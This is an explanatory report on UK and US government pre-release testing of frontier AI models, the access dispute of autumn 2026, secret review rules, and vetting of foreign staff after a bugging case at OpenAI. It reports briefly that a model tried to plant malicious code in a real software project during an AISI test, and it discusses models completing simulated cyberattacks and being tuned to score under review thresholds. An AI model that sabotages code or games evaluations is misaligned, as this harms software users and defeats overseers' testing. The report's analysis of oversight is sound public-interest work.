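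In a February 2025 interview relayed by Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said he would make the agreements mandatory and was confident that Trump would not object. But that July, another minister, asked about statutory powers, said that existing regulators should oversee most AI at the point where people use it, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). The agreements were still voluntary in October 2026.

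Companies had a reason to cooperate with the AI Security Institute (AISI), because it told them about weaknesses they could fix. They gave it more than paying customers get, including unreleased tools and details of safeguards from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* (2025). A tester who knows how a filter decides what to block can test its likely gaps instead of guessing.

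AISI had evaluated more than 30 frontier models by August 2026, according to *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* by CEPA, a Washington think tank. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to get Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Mythos Preview became the first model to finish AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

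AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. British ministers soon cited them in *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders*. The letter warned companies that AISI estimated the abilities of frontier models were doubling every four months instead of every eight.

The Star puts AISI's government funding at £360 million (about $480 million) and CAISI's at roughly $10 million in 2026. The British figure must cover several years, so this comparison overstates the gap. The Associated Press, in a report La Nación carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, puts CAISI's annual budget at about an eighth of AISI's. That is still a big difference, given that most of these models are made in the United States.

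### Sharing methods and sharing models

In 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly, share research and model access, and exchange staff, according to the AI Security Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. That November they published a joint test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In 2025 both institutes worked with Anthropic and OpenAI to find weaknesses in safeguards.

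They also belong to a wider group, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members include Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and the European Union, and Britain has coordinated it since December 2025, a minister said in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). AISI made separate agreements with Australia and Germany in May and June 2026.

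Methods are the easiest thing for these institutes to share. AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, so an institute in Singapore can give a model the same tasks and check whether it gets the same score. But the institute still needs the developer's permission to test a model before release. Joining the network doesn't provide that permission, and a promise between two governments to share access does little good if one of them later asks its companies to withhold it.

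### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to AISI. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from AISI before launch. Anthropic said that only American organisations had the model and that it was working with the US government to include foreign partners. Bloomberg reported, in an article carried by NDTV Profit, that Anthropic gave AISI no explanation.

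The likely explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported the White House request. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, and a British official confirmed the report the next day. A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before companies shared new models with partners. Asked why, the official said, "Because they're American companies", and said this was the policy for every new frontier model.

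Part of this makes sense, because Anthropic and OpenAI made the same argument for giving defenders a head start. The claim that the policy had always been the same is harder to believe. AISI had tested Fable before its release in June, as a minister told the House of Lords in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and it had tested GPT-6 Astra only days before Mythos 5.1 became an issue. Perhaps American agencies had gone first each time, and the request mainly formalised that order. But then AISI should have tested Mythos 5.1 soon afterwards, and there is no sign that it did.

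LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* states as fact that the request caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. That is plausible, but the date of the request isn't public, so Anthropic may have decided before receiving it. The request also had no legal force, unlike the 1946 law that shut Britain out of American nuclear research, but Anthropic had spent part of June under an export order and had good reason to avoid antagonizing the government.

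In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, Kelly (2026) names three more models that AISI may have missed, although neither the companies nor AISI confirmed this. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* includes the British government's statement on Astra. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* covers the first test that ministers announced after the reversal.

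| Model | Developer | Did AISI test it before release? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Anthropic | yes | Westminster Brief |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | yes | IT Pro |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | no | The Next Web |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | reportedly not | Kelly |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | reportedly not | Kelly |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | tests under way on 12 October | The Indian Express |

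British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expected the problem to get worse, because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He argued that a British-led network that depends on early access to American models can look to Washington like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, blamed Britain's reliance on voluntary cooperation and wanted governments to make independent testing compulsory. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it would give AISI little power over a model that the developer offers only to Americans, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1.

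### The reversal in October

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had withdrawn the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said in a speech at Imperial College London that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models". He credited talks at the United Nations and a meeting of AI developers that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland (quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*).

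Narayan named only Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model, but the September request had reportedly gone to OpenAI and Anthropic. His example therefore doesn't show that AISI had regained the access it had lost, and it is unclear whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. Because ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access, they could announce a success without saying which tests had been missed.

Narayan was confident about the current models, but when asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The White House has not publicly committed to letting AISI test the next models.

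### CAISI stops publishing

The American centre began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, and complained that others had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. Its work stayed much the same, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. It tested models under voluntary agreements and published some of the results.

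In April 2026 the White House made CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, resign within days of starting. In May it had CAISI take down an announcement about working with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. In June officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing assessments while agencies carried out the executive order of 2 June. The Wall Street Journal reported these events, citing unnamed people, in an article that Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued to test models internally.

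The stated reason for the halt ended in August, when the agencies finished their review framework, but the centre was still publishing nothing when the Associated Press reported on it on 8 November, and it doesn't appear to have resumed since. It also lacked a permanent head. Chris Fall, who took over in April, left in July, and Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent agency, would fill in.

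On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" but keep the existing legal definition, according to *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*, a Space.com report on how NASA complied. CAISI's second change of name, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), therefore matters less than it sounds.

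A more serious matter is who the staff report to. On 12 October The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The Associated Press, citing two former officials, instead described a request that staff report informally to a White House office. It is unclear whether anyone has moved.

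Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might soften or bury findings that embarrassed the industry. Others thought that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more influence and money. The critics' concern is reasonable, but the centre was never very independent. The Associated Press calls it an independent division of the Commerce Department, yet the commerce secretary reorganised it and the White House removed its director months before anyone reported the new arrangement. Publication was a better safeguard than independence, because officials would have found it awkward to contradict a public report.

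### A review framework nobody outside can read

In early August the White House briefed a few companies on its framework for the voluntary pre-release review and told them it would not publish the framework. Companies that weren't invited may decline to take part because they know too little about it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*.

Most of what is known comes from leaks. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) relays three terms that Axios got from people connected to the order: the review covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps; officials test them in secure computing environments; and the developer's own employees face limits on using the model during the 30-day review. If the last term is reported correctly, the review could delay safety research inside the company too, though it is unclear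 from the leak how strict the limits are.

On 2 September, Allen (2026) announced in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, had sued to get the framework under freedom of information law. Within two weeks the government had released 132 pages. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed very little. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that groups from the left and the right had meanwhile signed a joint letter asking for the framework.

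### What testers should keep secret

Some of this work has to be secret, because a full record of how a model broke into a piece of software would show others how to do it again. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* adds that the review gives the government early warning of new ways to attack and defend computer systems, which any government would keep to itself. It also says that secret tests don't inspire confidence, and compares them to approving a medicine by a secret method.

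There is also a case for having fewer testers. Researchers at RUSI, a British defence think tank, warned that outside evaluators' access could lead to leaks or give state-backed hackers a way in, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*. In July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real software project during a test by the AI Security Institute (AISI). The incident is publicly known because AISI published a report on it, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). It is a reason for American and British testers alike to isolate their tests better, but not much of a reason to prefer one nationality of tester.

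Outside researchers can't check CAISSI's unpublished tests for flaws. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, described one kind of flaw to the Associated Press, using the example of an agent that books a flight. A test that checks only whether the booking went through will miss a serious error the agent made along the way.

AISI's result for Mythos Preview shows how much a tester can disclose safely. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts, a sample so small that the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. Readers can calculate that range only because AISI published the number of attempts, which is of no use to a hacker. Congress learns much less from an official who says only that a model "can complete the attack".

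In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*, De Mooy (2026) similarly proposes that the government publish the level of ability that triggers a review but keep its test methods classified. Export rules have long worked this way, with published limits on encryption key length and chip performance.

A model's ability is harder to measure than the length of a key, however, because the score depends on how hard the tester tries. If a model has a 30 per cent chance of completing an attack on each independent attempt, it has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten. The same model could score below a 50 per cent threshold or far above it depending on the number of attempts, so the government would have to publish that number as well. Developers might also tune a model to score just under the threshold. Officials could guard against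 that by keeping the exact tasks secret and changing them often. A company that had missed the August briefing would still at least know whether to expect a review.

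## The dispute over foreign staff at AI companies, October–December 2026

During the June export order, OpenAI had told the government that American AI companies needed to hire the best people from anywhere. That position became harder to defend in October 2026, when the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi citizen, over a recorder hidden in a conference room. Some technology executives wanted companies to hire Americans instead. Two lawyers had already proposed checking foreign staff according to their jobs, and an OpenAI official had asked Congress for a faster route to citizenship.

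### The recorder behind the television

OpenAI's staff found an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco on about 30 September. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television about two days earlier, by the company's estimate. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, 35, on 9 October, according to the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), which summarises the criminal complaint. Press reports differ on the date, and The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026) gives 8 October, perhaps because prosecutors filed a motion in the case that day.

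Alfozan joined OpenAI in July 2025 and worked on the product team. Prosecutors say he had no authority to enter the room, where executives discussed research and business plans and met government officials. They allege in the complaint that he asked a productivity tool where the company's leaders and outside partners met. They also say that someone used a chatbot account linked to his wife to ask about building and hiding an audio recorder.

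The conference room had no camera when someone installed the recorder, so no footage shows who did it. OpenAI then put a camera in the room. CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* describes an image of Alfozan looking behind the television on 5 October. That day, security staff also opened a bag he had left in another room and found his identity card and a similar recorder.

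OpenAI called the recorder sophisticated, but it sells for $24 on Amazon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man*. OpenAI recovered no files from the recorder's memory card and said it had no sign that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

Prosecutors charged Alfozan with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. They did not charge him with espionage, stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. On 27 October, a grand jury indicted him on the same charge, covering the period from about 28 September to 5 October, as reported in World Journal's *涉竊聽OpenAI沙國籍前工程師 被大陪審團起訴*. He has pleaded not guilty.

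### From "foreign threats" to "no spy story"

Officials treated the case as a national security matter from the start. In the department's announcement, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, promised to protect American technology from "foreign threats". Alfozan's first lawyer, William Pernik, denied any foreign plot and pointed out that the charge concerned recording, not work for another government.

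On 19 October Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused bail because he thought Alfozan might flee. The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* gives the prosecutors' reasons. Alfozan had bought a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October. A member of the Saudi royal family had tried several times to recruit him for an AI project there. Alfozan's wife and baby had flown out the day after his arrest on tickets that a Saudi military official paid for. Pernik replied that his client had an interview for American citizenship on 6 November.

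In November the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, who also threw out Linwei Ding's espionage convictions, questioned whether Alfozan should stay in jail unless the government had evidence of something more serious. Alfozan's new lawyer, David Rizk, then asked again for bail. According to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), Rizk wrote that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or working as a Saudi agent.

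Prosecutors replied on 23 November with much more evidence of recording. They had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including recordings of dozens of OpenAI meetings throughout September, many of which covered possible trade secrets. He had apparently sorted the files by date and subject, used software to transcribe some and uploaded others to Dropbox, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*. Prosecutors had also found a photograph on his phone of a confidential document that appeared to set out the terms of a partnership between OpenAI and another company.

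Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the recordings total more than 160 hours and that at least one captured a meeting with a foreign government. Prosecutors said Alfozan had repeatedly asked an OpenAI tool about the company's dealings with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, and with the Saudi communications ministry. He had been in contact with the minister, who attended a discussion that Alfozan hosted in San Francisco in September. His lawyers described him as an overly curious tinkerer with no worse intentions.

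If prosecutors have described the files accurately, there is strong evidence that he recorded his colleagues. There is much less to show that he did it for Saudi Arabia, since he was openly a partner in a Riyadh investment firm and could have had business reasons to talk to a minister. Prosecutors themselves wrote in October that he might have wanted to enrich himself, to help a foreign government, or both.

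According to the complaint, the recorder was placed behind the television on about 28 September, so recordings from earlier that month must have come from an earlier hiding place or another device. It is unclear which, and the indictment doesn't cover those weeks.

On 24 November Tse released Alfozan on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. A prosecutor told the hearing that investigators had recovered 540 recordings from one device and found trade secrets on Alfozan's computer. Possession alone doesn't prove theft of trade secrets, because the crime requires intent to benefit someone other than the owner. The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

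### Hire Americans first

The day after the complaint became public, Palmer Luckey, who runs the weapons company Anduril, and Shaun Maguire, an investor at Sequoia Capital, argued on X that the industry should focus on hiring US citizens. Maguire thought that Silicon Valley had been extremely open and extremely naive about foreign spying, according to a Washington Post report that Infobae carried in Spanish. Later that month, advocacy groups warned that foreign nationals at AI companies threatened national security and that the government did little to oversee them, according to *Unvetted foreign workers at AI firms raise national security alarms, advocates warn* (Casiano, 2026).

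The case for excluding foreign staff doesn't depend on most of them being disloyal, because one person can copy a method that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and the company can't get the secret back. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told the Post that stealing was the fastest and cheapest way for other countries to catch up. A company that hires only citizens also has fewer employees whom another state can summon home. American security clearance rules follow similar reasoning.

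The Pentagon raised a related concern in March 2026, when its technology chief, Emil Michael, wrote in court papers that one reason for the department's dispute with Anthropic, a contractor, was the company's reliance on staff with ties to China. A company that wants military work might therefore hire fewer Chinese citizens even if no law requires it.

### Vet people according to their work

Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel had proposed an alternative in July, in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an article on the law and security site Just Security. According to the site, Khawam spent more than ten years as a State Department lawyer and now works at the Law Reform Institute. He and Schnabel wanted AI companies to copy the "technology control plans" that arms makers and chip companies use when they employ foreigners. These plans are written procedures for who may see controlled technology and under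 what conditions.

A company would first sort jobs by how much damage the person in each could do, then set the checks for each job accordingly.

| Work | Check |
|---|---|
| most jobs | immigration status, and a search for the person's name on government lists |
| using unreleased models, or testing them for help with weapons or hacking | review of "substantive contacts" with certain countries |
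| moving model weights or switching off safeguards | a more rigorous investigation |
| the most sensitive jobs of all | a detailed questionnaire, continuous checks, and guidelines adapted from federal security clearances |

The idea of substantive contacts comes from the State Department's arms-export rules. One rule sometimes allows a foreign company to show American military technology to staff of other nationalities if it screens them for such contacts. These contacts include regular travel to a listed country, continuing contact with its agents or citizens, business ties there, and other signs that the person might pass the technology on. Nationality alone does not disqualify anyone. For Lin, the Chinese engineer on a work visa, the company would ask what those contacts were and whether anyone could use them to pressure Lin.

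Khawam and Schnabel also propose that companies log the questions staff ask internal models and the answers they receive. Most firms record who opened a stored file, but a powerful model can produce controlled information that nobody had stored. The log would help a company find out what had leaked and report it.

For some jobs, a company would still have to apply for a separate export licence for each person. Arms-export rules are stricter, because the State Department's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese citizens. A company might therefore keep Lin off tests designed to make a model describe a weapon, but let Lin use the model for other work.

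The company would normally make the final decision. In NSPM-11, issued in June, Trump had offered AI companies government help with vetting. Khawam and Schnabel suggested that, in providing this help, agencies keep the intelligence to themselves and send the company only a recommendation on access.

This arrangement would also avoid a problem with California law. An employer there that hires an outside firm to investigate someone's background must disclose the inquiry, get written permission and offer a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told senators that these rules could prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a candidate shouldn't see a counterintelligence assessment. Khawam and Schnabel said that Congress could exempt a few sensitive AI jobs from such requirements.

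They did not propose an appeal, which is a serious weakness. A contractor's employee who loses a federal clearance case can normally get written reasons and ask for a hearing. Under their plan, Lin could lose access because an agency confused Lin with someone of the same name, and Lin and the company might never learn of the mistake. An independent reviewer with a clearance could check the evidence without showing it to Lin.

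### Recruit more people and make them citizens

Katrina Mulligan, a senior member of OpenAI's national security team, had argued at a Capitol Hill event in April for recruiting more foreigners. She called foreign staff a strategic asset for the country and asked for a fast track to citizenship, according to Infobae. She estimated that a significant number of OpenAI's employees were not American citizens, some of them Chinese, and said that only half of the world's 300 leading AI researchers were American.

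OpenAI benefits from a larger supply of engineers, but independent evidence supports Mulligan's premise. Georgetown's CSET found that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. That figure includes people who have since become citizens, so it overstates the share that a citizens-only policy would exclude.

Congress would have to act for people to get citizenship faster, since most must hold a green card for five years before applying. The administration had shown little interest. Lawfare recounts that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, was asked at a July 2025 event how the administration planned to recruit the best AI researchers. He talked mostly about electricians and other workers who build data centres, and proposed no changes to visas.

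A government might reasonably offer both Mulligan's plan and vetting. A Chinese researcher could agree to a thorough investigation in return for a quick and reliable decision on a green card. For Lin, who may have to leave the country when the H-1B visa runs out, this might be better than a check that only determines which files Lin can open.

### The green card problem

None of these proposals fits the Alfozan case well. He became a permanent resident in 2020, according to court documents, and was therefore not a foreign person under export law. A rule like the June order to Anthropic would have let him use every model. The order would have excluded Lin, whom nobody had accused of anything.

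A citizens-only rule would have excluded Alfozan when OpenAI hired him. But he was less than a month from his citizenship interview when the FBI arrested him, and he might soon have qualified under the same rule. Faster naturalization would have made him a citizen even earlier.

The same difficulty appears in an earlier case, in which prosecutors in 2019 accused two former Twitter employees of passing users' private information to Saudi officials. Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi citizen, fled the country. Ahmad Abouammo, whom a jury convicted in 2022, was a citizen of both the United States and Lebanon, according to The Seattle Times' *Federal prosecutors block the pretrial release of Seattle man accused of spying*. A rule against foreign citizens would have kept out only Alzabarah. An export rule also would not have covered Yuance Chen, a Chinese citizen with a green card whom the Justice Department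 more recently charged with secretly acting for the Chinese government.

Vetting by role would probably not have stopped Alfozan either. Khawam and Schnabel wrote about "foreign-person employees", and Alfozan was not one. Even if OpenAI had applied their scheme to everyone, an engineer on a product team might have needed only the lightest check. A deeper review would have found his publicly listed position at the Riyadh firm, but many honest engineers have similar side jobs.

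OpenAI found the recorder by searching the room, then identified a suspect by studying the device with its own models. A hidden camera provided some of the best evidence. All these methods would work equally well against Ellen, the American citizen. The company might also have noticed earlier that an engineer kept asking an internal tool about meetings he had no part in.

### When spies are rare

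Arrests for spying are rare compared with the number of foreigners in American technology companies, as the Post noted. When few people are guilty, even a fairly accurate check will mostly flag innocent ones. The share of flagged people who are actually thieves is

share = sp ÷ (sp + f(1 − p))

where p is the proportion of thieves on the staff, s is the chance that the check flags a thief, and f is the chance that it flags an honest person.

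Suppose, for illustration, that a company has 5,000 employees, five of whom are thieves, and that its check flags 80 per cent of thieves and 5 per cent of honest people. The check will flag four of the thieves and miss one. It will also flag about 250 of the other 4,995 employees, so fewer than 2 per cent of those flagged are guilty.

Being flagged need not end anyone's career. Suppose investigators interview all 254 people and clear nine-tenths of the honest ones, but also clear one of the thieves. The remaining list of three thieves and 25 honest people is much better, although most people on it still haven't done anything wrong.

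The company could instead drop the check and exclude every foreign citizen. If 2,000 of its employees are foreign citizens and four of the five thieves are among them, it would remove four thieves and 1,996 honest people. This would catch as many thieves as the initial check did, but it would affect eight times as many honest people, and they would lose their jobs instead of having an interview.

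Nobody knows what proportion of employees are thieves, and arrest figures include only those who were caught. If one employee in 50 were a thief, about a quarter of the people flagged by the same check would be guilty, and harsher measures would be easier to defend. Checking only the 200 people closest to the weights would flag about ten honest employees instead of 250. That is a good reason to vet by role, as long as the company has other ways to catch thieves in ordinary jobs.

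The average also doesn't show who gets flagged. Continuing contact with citizens of a listed country counts as substantive, so Lin's calls home count. Unless the reviewer considers what the contact involves, a check meant to replace exclusion by nationality could exclude nearly everyone from China.

### What an employer may lawfully do

American law already limits an "Americans first" hiring policy, because most employers may not reject refugees or most green-card holders for lacking citizenship. An employer may choose the citizen when two candidates are equally qualified, but it can't turn down a better-qualified refugee or protected green-card holder merely to hire an American. Workers who need a visa have less protection, because a company may refuse to sponsor visas at all.

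A company that followed Luckey's advice on its own would risk a lawsuit, but employers would have a defence if Trump issued an executive order requiring citizenship for certain jobs. The government's willingness to enforce the law also varies. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX for turning away refugees and people with asylum. The company had wrongly said that export law prevented it from hiring them. The department moved to drop the case in 2025.

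Another federal law, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, forbids discrimination by national origin and also protects Lin. It exempts jobs with security requirements under a statute or executive order, but a company's voluntary partnership with the NSA probably wouldn't count. Khawam and Schnabel discuss California's rules on background checks but not these federal laws. A company would face less legal risk if it asked everyone in a given job the same questions, including Ellen. Doing so would also have brought Alfozan into the scheme.

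### Relatives abroad and recruiters

The best argument for exclusion is that vetters can find out that Lin's parents live in Shanghai but cannot predict whether Chinese officials will one day threaten them. It was also the best argument in the dispute over the national laboratories, but it applies to Americans with parents in Shanghai too.

Faster citizenship might help a little, because adult citizens can sponsor their parents for green cards and permanent residents can't, though the parents might not want to move. A company could also give Lin someone to call if officials contact the family, and promise not to dismiss Lin for reporting pressure. Expecting dismissal would give Lin a strong reason to hide a threat.

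The messages that prosecutors quoted in Alfozan's case contain a job offer but no threat. "Saudi needs you more then the US," the royal contact wrote, and Alfozan replied "100", meaning he agreed. He had talked openly on a podcast about building expertise in America before going home. Many engineers have the same plan, and leaving for a competitor is legal if they take no secrets with them. If a company treated the plan itself as a warning sign, its staff would learn to keep quiet about it.

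Excluding foreigners could also send them to rivals. Khawam and Schnabel point out that China recruits leading scientists, including some with no previous ties to the country. The Federation of American Scientists similarly argues that a scientist denied a government grant because of a foreign affiliation still has the idea and may look for money elsewhere, possibly from a hostile state. The danger is greater at an AI company, because a dismissed engineer may remember unpublished methods that already work.

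For this reason, Simon called exclusion by nationality "strategic self-harm" and preferred to keep education and basic research open while protecting a few clearly defined sensitive areas. Frontier AI companies might be one of those areas, so his argument doesn't settle how they should treat their staff.

The size of the loss is uncertain. Khawam and Schnabel cite a figure that 72 per cent of China-educated AI researchers work at American institutions. In the Carnegie Endowment's newer count, 69 per cent of Chinese-origin authors at NeurIPS 2025 worked in China, which is hard to reconcile with that figure. Many of the people a ban would keep out may therefore never have planned to come. Others might go to London or Toronto, as many Chinese students did after 2016, which is less alarming for the United States than a gain for Beijing.

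### What Washington and the companies agreed

In September, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require AI companies that work with the Pentagon, but not other AI companies, to explain how they vet their staff. The bill would not by itself exclude anyone.

Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argued in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, published on 30 November, that Washington must treat the security of frontier AI companies as its own responsibility, not as a private business decision. They have a point in one respect, since an intelligence agency may know things about a job applicant that OpenAI can't find out. But in June the government had cut off Anthropic's foreign staff without explaining what any of them had done. If agencies take charge of vetting, staff will need a way to challenge their decisions.

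Three days after that article appeared, members of the White House's AI task force met Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX to discuss the voluntary accord the companies had signed in September. According to CNA, they agreed that by 31 December each company would have an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring the safety of its models, and would announce how it will stop models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly. Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027, and a committee of each board should also have met by then to review compliance.

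None of the listed commitments concerns foreign staff, background checks or spying by employees. No agency appears to have announced a vetting partnership under NSPM-11, although Trump's deadline for forming such partnerships passed in early October, within days of Alfozan's arrest.
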